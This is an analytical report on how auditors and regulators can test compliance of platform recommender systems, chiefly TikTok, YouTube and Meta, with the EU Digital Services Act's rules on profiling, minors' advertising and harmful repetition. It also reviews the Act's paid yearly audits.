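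It is safest to make all the accounts identical in any input that the platform might lawfully keep using once profiling is off. The accounts therefore follow no one and all treat the recorded videos alike. Auditors can vary one of these inputs in a separate run to measure how much it contributes.

Auditors cannot hold constant which videos each account has already seen, because the audit compares accounts with different viewing histories. If the platform removes seen videos, a cooking account will miss some popular cooking videos that a football account still receives. The feeds then differ even though the system has made no prediction about anyone. The direction of the difference helps distinguish the two causes, because profiling should give a cooking account more cooking videos than a football account, whereas removing seen videos should give it fewer.

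### When the feeds do not differ

If the p-value is 0.4, the auditors have found no evidence that history affects the feed. This does not prove compliance, because a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect, and the test covers only the histories that the auditors chose. A system that does not respond to an interest in cooking might still respond to signs of age, pregnancy or political opinion.

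Article 38 concerns how the platform produces the feed. Suppose the recommender infers each user's age group from their behaviour and classifies all ten accounts as young adults. It will treat them alike, so the experiment will find no differences, even though every feed is based on profiling.

Outside auditors can still say something stronger than "we found no difference" if they set an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest effect they are prepared to treat as negligible. They then test whether the data rule out a larger effect.

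Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points in the share of cooking videos, and that this share varies between identical accounts with a standard deviation of 4 points. The auditors compare five accounts with five and find 1 point more cooking in the cooking group. The 90 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, is

1 ± t × 4 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of accounts in each group and t is a standard factor that depends on n. For five accounts, t is 1.86 and the interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7 points. It extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. With 20 accounts in each group, t is 1.69 and the same 1-point difference gives an interval from −1.1 to 3.1, which lies within the margin. (The usual choice is a 90 percent interval because it allows a 5 percent error at each end.) Neither experiment finds a significant difference, but only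 the larger one supports the claim that any effect of these histories is small.

Auditors must set the margin before they know the interval, because afterwards they can always choose a margin that contains it. They can base the margin on the effect that profiling has when users leave it on. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, the gap in cooking videos was 36 points. If turning profiling off should remove at least nine tenths of such an effect, the margin would be 3.6 points, and the experiment with 20 accounts per group would just pass. A much smaller difference might matter for content about self-harm.

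Article 38 contains no tolerance. A platform that used profiles to select one video in a hundred would probably pass the equivalence test but, on a literal reading, still break the rule. A finding of equivalence therefore shows only that any effect of profiling is small. It could help a regulator decide whether to demand internal records, but it cannot replace them.

### What the platform learns while profiling is off

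A feed can be free of profiling while the platform keeps building a profile in the background to use when the user switches back. The EDPB's guidelines state that a platform should not keep collecting and processing data to profile the user while the non-profiling option is on. Meta objected in its response to the draft that neither the DSA nor the GDPR contains such a ban, and that people who move between feeds do not expect one choice to make another feed worse. The Board kept the recommendation in the final version.

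Meta is probably right that someone who tries the chronological feed for an evening would not want to lose a profile built over years. But the guidelines refer to continuing to collect and process data, which does not obviously require a platform to delete the data it already has. If the platform kept that data, the profiled feed would lack only information about what the user did while profiling was off.

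Auditors can also test whether a platform keeps behavioural data while profiling is off. They switch profiling off on new accounts and have half of them watch gardening videos to the end while the others skip everything. Then they switch profiling on for all the accounts and immediately compare the feeds. If the first group gets clearly more gardening videos, the platform has stored what those accounts did while profiling was off and used it to predict their interests. That would conflict with the EDPB's reading of data protection law, though not necessarily with Article 38, which covers only the feed that users see while profiling is off. If the feeds do not differ, the platform may still have stored the data but not yet used it.

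## What can audits show about banned profiling and harmful repetition?

Articles 27(3) and 38 leave it to users to turn profiling off. Article 28(2) bans the use of profiling for advertisements shown to users the platform knows to be minors, so an auditor who can prove one such case has found a breach. The rules are less definite for a feed that shows an unhappy teenager one sad video after another. Articles 34 and 35 require the platform to examine that risk diligently and take reasonable measures against it, so an auditor can't settle whether it complied just by pointing to the videos, however many there are.

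Researchers at KInIT tested TikTok's compliance with the advertising ban in December 2025, and the Commission announced its findings on repetition on the platform in November 2026.

### Pairing minors with adults

Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran pairs of accounts on TikTok's website, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. They kept the age gap small so that any difference would reflect the users' legal status rather than generational tastes. The accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest and ran at the same time, and all appeared to be in Germany. The four pairs' interests were beauty, fitness, gaming and politics, but the researchers later dropped the politics pair. TikTok could tell the accounts' ages only from the date of birth given at registration.

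For one day, each account searched for its subject and watched, liked and bookmarked up to 25 matching videos. It then used the For You feed for an hour a day over ten days, treating matching videos the same way and skipping the rest.

Afterwards, a model that can read images examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four groups:

- formal advertisements, which carry TikTok's own "Ad" or "Sponsored" label because somebody paid TikTok to promote them
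- disclosed advertisements, which the creator has marked as a paid partnership or as promotional content
- undisclosed advertisements, which have no such label but show signs of selling, such as a discount code
- videos with no commercial purpose

Still frames have no sound, so the model probably missed some products that creators only talked about. Even so, it classified 1,346 of the 7,095 videos as advertisements: 543 formal, 52 disclosed and 751 undisclosed.

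The model also gave each advertisement a topic. For each account, the researchers calculated the share of advertisements that matched its interest, then subtracted a baseline, the share on the same topic among advertisements shown to the other accounts in that age group. They call the difference the profiling effect. For example, 58 of the adult fitness account's 301 formal advertisements were about fitness (19.3 percent), compared with 19 of the 214 shown to the other two adult accounts (8.9 percent), so the effect was 10.4 percentage points.

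| Account | Formal advertisements matching its interest | Profiling effect (points) | Other commercial videos matching its interest | Profiling effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | −23.8 | 136 of 148 | +86.3 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | +16.4 | 154 of 240 | +60.5 |
| Fitness, minor | None received | – | 40 of 45 | +83.7 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | +10.4 | 214 of 233 | +67.2 |
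| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | +33.3 | 41 of 44 | +93.2 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | +14.4 | 82 of 93 | +87.3 |

### How much 28 advertisements can prove

Formal advertisements made up about 1 percent of the minors' videos (28 of 2,395) and 11 percent of the adults' (515 of 4,700). This suggests that TikTok took the declared ages into account, which matters because the ban depends on what the platform knows about a user's age. The beauty pair is a puzzling exception, since the minor received 21 formal advertisements and the adult only six.

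Solarova and colleagues found no consistent sign that TikTok matched formal advertisements to the minors' interests, and concluded that its advertising system complies with Article 28(2). The finding is fair, but 28 advertisements are too few to support the conclusion. The fitness account received no advertisements. On the gaming account, an effect as large as the adult's 14 points would have been one advertisement out of seven. If TikTok had profiled these minors as it profiled the adults, the experiment would probably have missed it.

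The gaming account's result even points towards profiling. Three of its seven formal advertisements were about gaming, compared with two of 21 for the other minors, and the paper's table marks the difference as significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers dismiss the difference because the numbers are so small, which seems right. Their test gives a p-value of about 0.046, but it relies on an approximation that needs larger samples. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives about 0.08.

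To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 14 points, auditors would need roughly 100 formal advertisements in each of the two groups they compare. The minors' accounts each received about nine over ten days, so an audit of that length would need more than 20 accounts in total. It would need even more if advertisements shown to the same account tend to be alike.

Even a large sample of matching advertisements would leave room for dispute. TikTok might have placed a game advertisement next to gaming videos because of the videos' content, without evaluating the user. An advertiser could also target girls whom TikTok has inferred to be anxious about school, which would be profiling but would not show up as an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. Auditors could partly address these problems with little effort by recording the reason TikTok gives for each advertisement, since Article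 26(1) requires platforms to show users the main targeting parameters. If TikTok told a 16-year-old that an advertisement was based on an inferred interest, auditors would have little need for statistical evidence of profiling.

The experiment also covers only teenagers who give their real age. A teenager who registers as a 20-year-old would presumably get the adult feed, and a regulator would then have to show that TikTok knew the stated age was false.

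### Commercial videos outside the ban

The minors received 237 commercial videos that were not formal advertisements, and 217 (92 percent) matched their interests. Creators had labelled only 14 of them. Three accounts is again a small sample, but the pattern is the same for all six accounts, adults included. If the assigned interests had made no difference, reassigning the three interests within each age group would not affect the result. Of the 36 possible assignments, only the real one produces such a good match, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

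So the recommender almost certainly used what these minors had watched and liked to choose commercial videos for them. It is less clear whether the recommender treated those videos as advertising. TikTok's system may handle an unlabelled make-up promotion like any other make-up video. To find out whether commercial videos get special treatment, auditors would need to know what share of the ordinary videos matched each account's interest. If 90 percent of the beauty account's ordinary videos were also about beauty, the recommender was not treating the commercial ones differently. The paper does not report that share, although the bots classified every video by subject to decide whether to watch it.

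In their best-known figure, Solarova and colleagues report that profiling of minors through these videos was five to eight times stronger than profiling of adults through formal advertising. This figure doesn't isolate the difference between minors and adults, because it also compares the main recommender with the system that delivers paid advertisements. For the same kind of commercial video, the effects were closer, at 60 to 87 points for adults and 84 to 93 for minors.

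Whether any of this is a breach depends on whether somebody paid the platform to promote the videos, because the DSA's definition of advertising covers only such videos. TikTok would break Article 28(2) if it used profiling to show 16-year-old girls interested in make-up a video that a cosmetics company had paid it to promote. It would not break the article by using the same profiling to recommend an influencer's sponsored video if the sponsor had paid only the influencer. An older EU directive on misleading advertising (2006/114/EC) defines advertising by its commercial purpose. If the DSA used that definition, the same 217 matching videos would be evidence of a breach.

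Outsiders cannot see the payments, so the researchers relied on labels to tell the groups apart. If somebody paid TikTok to promote a video and TikTok failed to label it, the study would have counted it as undisclosed and treated a possible breach as a video that the ban doesn't cover. Auditors could look up unlabelled videos in TikTok's public library of the advertisements it is paid to show, but they would be relying on TikTok to have listed them all.

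EU consumer law prohibits hidden advertising, and TikTok's own policies require creators to declare commercial content. But Article 26(2) of the DSA requires a platform only to give creators a way to declare it, which TikTok does. Solarova and colleagues want the law to define advertising by its purpose, extend the ban on profiling minors to all such advertising, and make platforms find and correct missing labels. They argue that if their small model can classify about 90 percent of videos correctly, a platform should do better.

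About 11 percent of the minors' videos were commercial. If a model misclassifies one in ten commercial videos and one in ten ordinary ones, roughly half the videos it flags as commercial will be ordinary, because ordinary videos are much more common. A platform that removed every flagged video from personalised feeds would therefore restrict many teenagers who were only talking about their gym routine. This is a reason to improve detection, and perhaps to provide a right of appeal, more than a reason to leave the gap as it is.

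### The Commission's case against the For You feed

No similar definition settles the case of harmful repetition. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, the European Commission says it suspects that TikTok did not adequately assess, under Article 34, how its algorithm may lead users into "rabbit holes", meaning long runs of similar videos that are hard to get out of. It also suspects that TikTok's safeguards are not reasonable, proportionate and effective under Article 35.

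Martin reports that the investigators examined about 20,000 videos with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials cited the trends "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" as content that can look harmless until someone sees a lot of it. An audit that counted rule violations would find none, because no single video breaks the rules.

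The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's techniques for diversifying the feed do not reduce similar content enough, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "Not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the press release's explanation that the algorithm puts users' viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content".

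Independent research supports parts of this. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the effect of "Not interested" often faded, and Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos several times strongly affected recommendations on TikTok's website. Neither team studied videos about sadness or body image, or tested whether viewing time outweighs an objection. Auditors could test this directly by having some accounts watch sad videos to the end and then mark them "Not interested", while others skip such videos without marking them. If the accounts that watched and objected then received more sad videos than those that skipped, the result would confirm the Commission's claim that viewing time outweighs an objection.

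Outsiders cannot easily judge the Commission's own evidence. The 20,000 videos could have come from 100 accounts with 200 videos each or ten accounts with 2,000 each, and the first would be much more informative. Officials keep the test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, and this secrecy may become an issue when TikTok defends itself. Somebody also had to decide which videos belonged to a harmful theme. A video titled "What I eat in a day" might show a crash diet or a chef's lunch. In a published audit, researchers would report how often the experts classifying the videos agreed.

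The investigators had internal documents and data from TikTok, which outside auditors lack. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for measuring how often similar videos appear, but the claim that TikTok failed to analyse a risk properly depends on the internal documents.

TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", says they "distort our platform's architecture", and says users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The statement doesn't identify a specific error. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before the Commission decides.

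According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission thinks TikTok needs to change the design of the feed, for example by:

- relying more on users' explicit preferences
- no longer using viewing time to choose recommendations
- making user controls easier to find and use
- testing the algorithm regularly

The second change would be the easiest to verify. If TikTok stopped using viewing time, an account that watched each sad video four times should get no more of them than one that skipped them, as long as both behaved identically in every other way. Auditors could set an equivalence margin and use enough accounts to rule out any larger difference.

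It is less certain that this change would end the rabbit holes. Someone who feels miserable may well like and save sad videos as well as watch them, and a feed based on likes and saves would still fill up with them. Many users also rarely do more than watch, so TikTok would know less about what they enjoy. The Commission's best reply is probably that people can't easily avoid pausing at something upsetting, but they can choose not to like or save it.

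### What TikTok measured in its own assessment

TikTok had written about this risk before the Commission announced its findings. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, where the company calls the problem "Concentrated Content". TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

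TikTok's main countermeasure, which it calls dispersion, is designing its models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on themes that are allowed but may cause problems when repeated. The report doesn't specify how much repetition is too much. It states that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information", which an auditor can't check.

Dispersion also has a slightly different aim from the Commission's. It is meant to break up series of similar videos, while the Commission wants similar content to appear less often. If a feed of 200 videos contained 40 sad ones in a row, dispersion could spread them out to one in every five, but the user would still see 40 sad videos. TikTok could then truthfully say that the measure works, even though the Commission would be right that it does not reduce how often similar content appears.

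Auditors can test for both long series of sad videos and their overall frequency if they record the order of the videos. Series also occur by chance, so auditors need a baseline. If each video has an even chance of being sad, a feed of 200 will contain at least five sad ones in a row about 97 percent of the time. If the chance is one in five, this happens only about 5 percent of the time. Auditors could therefore shuffle each recorded feed many times and measure the series in each shuffled version. If dispersion works, the series in the real feed should be shorter than in most of the shuffled ones. To test frequency, auditors would compare the share of sad videos with the share in control accounts.

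According to Isola, TikTok's report contains neither kind of result. The report supports its rating of the risk that remains after countermeasures by citing the number of videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so removals could double from one year to the next even if dispersion had stopped working altogether.

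TikTok reports how many people used the tools it offers users, but this isn't evidence that the tools work either. People might press "Not interested" millions of times because it works well, or because they have to keep pressing it. To tell which, TikTok would have to measure what happened to their feeds afterwards, and it is in a far better position to do so than any outsider.

The ratings have a similar weakness, because TikTok gives one set of ratings to the whole category "Online Engagement Risks", which covers extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges as well as repetition. It rates the category Medium-High before countermeasures and Medium after them. The improvement might be due entirely to the removal of dangerous challenges. Isola concludes that readers cannot easily reconstruct how TikTok assessed the harm from repeated recommendations.

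In TikTok's defence, the DSA allows platforms to leave confidential information out of the published version of a risk assessment, and a precise description of dispersion could help people evade it. The Commission receives the complete version, so its case may include details that the public version omits. Still, TikTok could publish the average length of a series before and after dispersion without revealing how the system works.

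### The users without the protection

TikTok may already have the best possible evidence on this question. Martin relays a Bloomberg story about an internal TikTok review. According to the story, TikTok kept a control group of about 10 percent of its users, who did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The control group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

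The review is confidential, so the 10 percent figure is second-hand. Martin does not report how TikTok chose the users, how long it withheld the changes or what it learned. Nasca was in the group, but that does not show that the changes would have saved him, because nobody can know what he would have seen or done with them in place.

Data from the whole group might show whether the design changes had an effect, which a single case cannot show. If TikTok assigned the protection at random, users with and without it should have been alike at the start, and later differences beyond chance would be due to the design changes. This comparison would separate the feed's effect from users' own choices, which is hard to do with data donation, and it would involve real users with real habits, which bot studies cannot.

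Platforms have enough users for an experiment to detect rare effects. If an experiment covered ten million users, with one million of them in the control group, and one in 1,000 unprotected users searched for self-harm content in a given month, the control group would contain about 1,000 such users. If the protection reduced that rate by a tenth, the difference between the groups would be about three times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. A university study with a few hundred volunteers would be far too small to detect it.

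TikTok would need to report how much repetition each group saw and how each group fared. If repetition and signs of distress both fell, the risk was real and the measure helped, and TikTok would have to explain why it kept withholding the measure. If repetition hardly changed, the measure was weak, as the Commission says the current version is. A large fall in repetition with no other change would help TikTok most, though searches and hours of use might be poor indicators of how people feel.

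Even so, the comparison would show only what an early version of the safeguards achieved, not whether the remaining repetition was safe. Nasca died before the EU adopted the DSA, so withholding the protection at that time could not have breached it. But the Commission can request such data under Article 40, and a platform that runs experiments on its safeguards for commercial reasons can hardly claim that it cannot test them.

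### How quickly a bot's feed narrows

Without such data, outsiders have to rely on bots. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026) describes bots with different interests that used the For You feed. Content matching their interests increased strongly, and most of the rapid growth typically came within the first 200 videos. The median user in Zannettou and colleagues' data would watch that many in little more than two days.

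The study found such amplification for every interest it tested, though the strength and speed varied. It also reports that the variety of hashtags fell sharply as amplification rose. That drop is partly a matter of definition, because a feed with more cooking videos will contain more of the same cooking hashtags. The journal received the paper in April 2025, so the results don't reflect any changes TikTok has made since.

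*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* shows how much the subject matters. In September 2025, 32 of its 68 accounts, all apparently in the United States, began by watching 25 videos about one contested topic each. They then used the For You feed for 15 days, and watched and liked any videos that matched their topic and their side of the argument, as well as any about cooking. Each topic had eight accounts, and together the eight received the following numbers of videos on their topic:

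| Topic | Videos received on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

The accounts interested in politics were shown mostly relevant videos almost from the start. About 10 to 20 percent of their videos were usually on unrelated subjects, but towards the end of the third and sixth days, the share of relevant videos fell to about a fifth before recovering. Auditors who stopped on one of those days would have reported that the rabbit hole effect had disappeared.

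By contrast, eight accounts that had together watched 200 videos about climate change received six more in two weeks. The accounts that rejected vaccines received only about two relevant videos each. The researchers see signs that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They checked whether political videos are simply more common and found that the leading hashtags on vaccination were about as popular as those on politics. Another possible explanation is that the bots skipped videos that took the opposite side and TikTok treated this as a lack of interest in the whole topic.

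If TikTok does hold these topics back, it can keep a theme out of a feed even when a user has shown interest in it. That would matter under Article 35, because a regulator could ask why TikTok doesn't do the same for extreme dieting. But the experiment does not establish the cause, and it shows that a result for one topic may not apply to another. Neither study reports results for videos about sadness or body image, the subjects of the Commission's case.

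### From repetition to harm, and from harm to a breach

If an auditor fills that gap and finds that bots that linger on sad videos soon get feeds in which 40 percent of the videos are sad, the auditor has shown that the recommender can respond this way to that behaviour. The auditor would need donated histories to estimate how many people behave like that. Even a very small share may be a large number of people. TikTok has about 169 million monthly users in the EU, according to a figure cited by Solarova and colleagues, so a feed that only one in 500 of them sees reaches more than 300,000 people.

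Auditors would then have to show from the histories that the recommender, not the user's own searches, caused the sad videos to keep appearing. They could adapt Hosseinmardi and colleagues' method and replay the histories with bots that stop searching at some point.

None of this measures harm, because bots have no well-being and a person with a sad feed may have been unhappy already. Some people find comfort in hearing from others who have been through the same thing, so the same 50 videos might help one viewer and hurt another. Researchers can't ethically give vulnerable teenagers more distressing content to see what happens, but they could give half of a group of volunteers software that filters some of it out, and compare how both halves feel after a month. Only a platform has enough users to study rare and serious outcomes.

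The law does not require all of this evidence. Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that TikTok's feed made any particular person ill. It has to show that the risk was foreseeable and that TikTok's analysis of it was inadequate. A bot study and expert opinion may be enough to show that the risk was foreseeable, and TikTok's own account of "Concentrated Content" makes it hard for the company to claim that it was unaware of the risk. The experiment has little bearing on whether TikTok's analysis was inadequate, because a platform that fails to assess a risk breaks Article 34 even if the risk later turns out to be small.

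Article 35 is harder to apply because it requires a judgement about what would have been reasonable. A safeguard that halves repetition may still be inadequate if a simple alternative would have cut it by nine tenths. But platforms must also consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. A filter that removed every series of videos about depression, for example, would also cut people off from support and information. An audit can compare how well two safeguards work, but it can't decide how much free expression is worth giving up for the more effective one.

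### What the KIDS Act would make testable

The Commission wants to turn part of this judgement into a rule. According to Martin, its proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired the provision.

The word "solely" would make compliance with this prohibition easier to prove than a breach. Auditors could create accounts for 14-year-olds that watch and like exactly the same videos, choose gardening from a list of interests on half of them, and check whether those accounts receive more gardening videos. A clear difference would show that the feed uses something besides engagement and therefore complies. To prove a breach, auditors would have to rule out every other signal, including ones they can't vary or don't know about. Breaches of the ban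 on profiled advertising, by contrast, are easier to prove than compliance.

A platform might also comply without changing much. If a child's stated interests affected two videos in 200, the feed would no longer rely solely on engagement, even though the other 198 videos would be the same as before. Compliance would depend heavily on what the final law counts as an engagement signal. Viewing time is clearly one, but a like is both engagement and a statement of preference, and a platform could argue that "Not interested" belongs in either category.

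The European Parliament and the member states' governments can still amend the proposal. If they want a rule that auditors can check from outside, they could limit what the recommender shows instead of what goes into it. For example, the rule could cap a topic's share of the next 200 videos after a child rejects it, and require the platform to respect the rejection for a set number of weeks. Any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and platforms would probably tune their systems to stay just under it. But auditors could find a breach with a few dozen accounts, without knowing how the recommender works or proving that anybody came to harm.

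## What do the yearly audits that platforms pay for establish?

The firms that carry out the yearly audits under Article 37 can read a recommender's code and question the platform's engineers, while outsiders have to infer how it works. In the reports published in late 2025, no very large platform or search engine received a negative opinion on its duties under Articles 27 and 38. How much this shows about compliance depends on what the firms tested and whose definitions they used.

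### What the auditor signs

Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) shows how such an audit works. The accountancy firm EY examined YouTube's compliance from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. Google's managers signed a statement that YouTube had complied with its duties, apart from some listed exceptions. EY collected evidence for seven months and then gave its opinion on whether YouTube had complied "in all material respects".

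EY followed the assurance standard ISAE 3000. It typically questioned managers, asked them to walk through the procedure, and inspected documents or settings. Sometimes it also repeated the steps itself. The aim is "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty.

An auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The auditor can also issue a disclaimer, which means that it could not reach a conclusion, so a disclaimer is not evidence for or against compliance. KPMG, which audited TikTok, issued one on the general duty to protect minors under Article 28(1) because the Commission was already investigating the matter.

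EY also set a threshold for how serious a failure had to be. For Article 38, as for other duties, a control had to work for at least 95 percent of the period and have an error rate of no more than 5 percent, though a smaller problem could still count if it mattered for some other reason. Over 278 days, a non-profiling option could be missing for almost two weeks without crossing the threshold. Meta's failure to replace the old interface for 4 percent of users by early 2026 would also have fallen below it. Article 38 allows no such tolerance, although auditors need some threshold because nobody can certify that a system never failed.

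The samples are small compared with those in experiments. EY's minimum was 25 items for a control that had operated more than 250 times, if EY also had other evidence. When it relied on a single control or only on direct tests, it took a larger sample, such as 60, or did additional checks. If 5 percent of the items were faulty, a random sample of 25 would contain no faulty items 28 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 only 5 percent of the time. This method suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody approved a software change, but it can't measure how strongly a setting alters a feed.

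EY acknowledges some of these limits. It examined only certain aspects of some of YouTube's algorithms, and states that it gives no assurance about their design, operation or monitoring.

EY gave a positive opinion on Google's compliance with Article 35 after finding that the company had diligently chosen its measures against systemic risks. Google was still evaluating those measures at the end of the audit period, so EY had "no instances to test" of whether they were reasonable, proportionate and effective. Somebody who read only the verdict would probably think EY had found that the measures worked.

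### What EY and KPMG checked

Solarova and colleagues compared the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which total about 180 pages. KPMG wrote the TikTok report and EY wrote the other three. *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, an analysis by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, also covers Pinterest, Snapchat and X. The two analyses and EY's original report on YouTube show how differently the auditors tested the same two duties.

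| Platform and auditor | User control, Article 27(3) | Non-profiling option, Article 38 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Inspected code and compared recommendations before and after turning profiling off |
| Facebook and Instagram, EY | Inspected the services and found the choice available and easily accessible | Checked that Facebook offered an option |
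| TikTok, KPMG | Found that the options changed the recommendations, but lacked evidence for the whole period | Examined the option's design and found that it uses location |

KPMG's tests showed that TikTok's user control options did alter the recommendations, but KPMG could not conclude that the options had worked throughout the audit period. TikTok kept changing its recommenders, and KPMG "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes", any of which might have stopped an option from working.

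EY determined that, on YouTube, "the user's selected options influence the main parameters of the recommender system". The published report does not say how many accounts or recommendations EY compared, or how much the recommendations differed. EY's statement would be true whether a setting changed one recommendation in a hundred or 90.

The same problem affects EY's finding that YouTube's recommendations were not based on profiling once the relevant settings were off. Comparing recommendations cannot establish this on its own. EY also inspected the code, which is better evidence, and found that the recommender receives the user's choice as an input. An outsider could not have checked this. But it does not show that the recommender then ignores all the data it could use for profiling. EY may have checked that too and left it out of the published version, which omits confidential details.

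EY's finding that Facebook's controls were easily accessible is harder to assess. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that EY did not explain how it reached this conclusion or whether it used any data. EY reached the same conclusion for Instagram in a nearly identical report, but the Amsterdam court later found the option too hard to reach on several of Instagram's screens. The apps may have changed in between, but the auditor and the judge may also have understood "easily accessible" differently.

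The auditors' methods for the advertising duties varied just as much. EY wrote that YouTube distinguished minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but published no accuracy figure. For Meta, it accepted users' stated age as the test of "reasonable certainty". To check compliance with the ban on using sensitive data, EY relied on YouTube's limited targeting options and Meta's contracts with advertisers, while KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked forbidden keywords. None of these checks would reveal a delivery system that had learned from viewing habits to show diet products to people with eating disorders.

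Solarova and colleagues find it worrying that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted that it lacked evidence, while other platforms received positive conclusions for claims that their auditors had not backed with figures. This could discourage auditors from being candid. However, KPMG wrote only one of the four reports, so we can't tell from the comparison whether TikTok's negative conclusions result from KPMG's strictness or TikTok's record-keeping. An auditor that lacks evidence for part of the audit period also shouldn't give a clean opinion on all of it.

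They also criticise assurance audits for checking a system at a single moment. This is only partly true of the YouTube audit. EY inspected code, documentation and monitoring reports, and found that the relevant functions had not changed significantly during the period. Such records can cover months that no tester observed. But the monitoring tracked the recommender's performance and quality, and a recommender can do well on both while using data it should ignore.

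### Who defines a main parameter?

According to EY, professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria. Where the DSA is vague, the platform therefore supplies a definition, and EY decides whether it is reasonable. EY can recommend improvements or reject the definition as insufficient. The prohibition makes sense in accountancy, where auditors check a company's figures against rules that somebody else has written, but under the DSA it means that the platform writes part of the rule it is audited against.

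The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that platforms defined "main parameters" very differently. TikTok defined them as "broad categories of signals", and Snapchat's owner as the "primary factors determining output". The audits of YouTube and X gave no definition.

The choice of definition can decide the result. Suppose a platform discloses that it uses "interactions", "video information" and "user information", but doesn't mention that viewing time has far more influence than anything else. The three categories could be enough under TikTok's definition, while under Snapchat's an auditor could object that the platform had left out a primary factor. Two platforms with equally uninformative descriptions could receive different opinions, or the platform with the worse description could receive the better opinion.

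The definitions of "directly and easily accessible" vary in the same way. Pinterest specified that the choice first appears as a pop-up on the homepage and is one click away, which anybody can test. Snapchat's owner interpreted "easily accessible" as "available to all users", so even a setting six menus deep would qualify. TikTok blacked out its definition of "easily accessible" in the published report, so readers can't tell what standard the auditor applied.

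This also matters to researchers who use the reports. Wengeler and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, cite an analysis that found the same inconsistency, and they argue that it prevents meaningful comparison. They had tried to find out how TikTok's labels for political content affect the feed. They could have learned from an audit whether those labels were a main parameter, but only if the audit had used a definition detailed enough to distinguish one signal from another.

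### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The second round of reports was much more favorable to the platforms. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. In the first round, between 13 and 25 percent of opinions on the various parts of Articles 27 and 38 were negative. In the second round, none were negative, and 70 to 80 percent were positive without comments. The most common remaining complaint was that platforms gave too little detail about how they weight their parameters.

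The methods seem to have changed less than the conclusions. Auditors still tested these duties directly or combined direct tests with checks of the company's internal controls. KPMG found no service whose controls were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone. It attributes the earlier negative opinions to insufficient controls, so the improvement may mostly reflect better procedures and documentation. These are useful, but they don't show that turning off profiling now changes a user's feed. The second round also included four new services, so the two sets of percentages cover slightly different groups. KPMG sells these audits, so it has some interest in presenting them as a success, although its analysis lists many weaknesses.

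The overall opinions are even less informative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion, although only 6 percent of the opinions on individual duties were negative. X received no negative opinions on individual duties, but its auditor gave it a negative overall opinion because of the Commission's many investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

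Investigations also left gaps in the findings on systemic risk. Thirty percent of opinions on Article 35 were positive without comments, and 17 percent of the audits reached no conclusion. KPMG links the missing conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 to investigations of several social media platforms. Auditors have good reason not to pre-empt the Commission, but their audits therefore provide the least evidence about the platforms that regulators are investigating.

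The third round may bring a more important change. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) expected that platforms and auditors could use the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which cover recommender systems among other things, as a benchmark. The guidelines are not binding, but an auditor who uses them no longer has to judge a platform only by the platform's own definitions.

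Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with the guidelines. Some of the year's documents were still missing when they wrote on 1 December, so it is too early to say whether the conclusions on Articles 27 and 38 have changed again.

### Choosing one's own auditor

The European Commission's detailed rules for these audits define the auditor as an organisation the platform has contracted. The platform also has to verify that the auditor is independent, and should take particular care that the auditor doesn't sell it other services. So the platform selects the auditor, pays it and checks its independence, even though the platform benefits if the audit is lenient.

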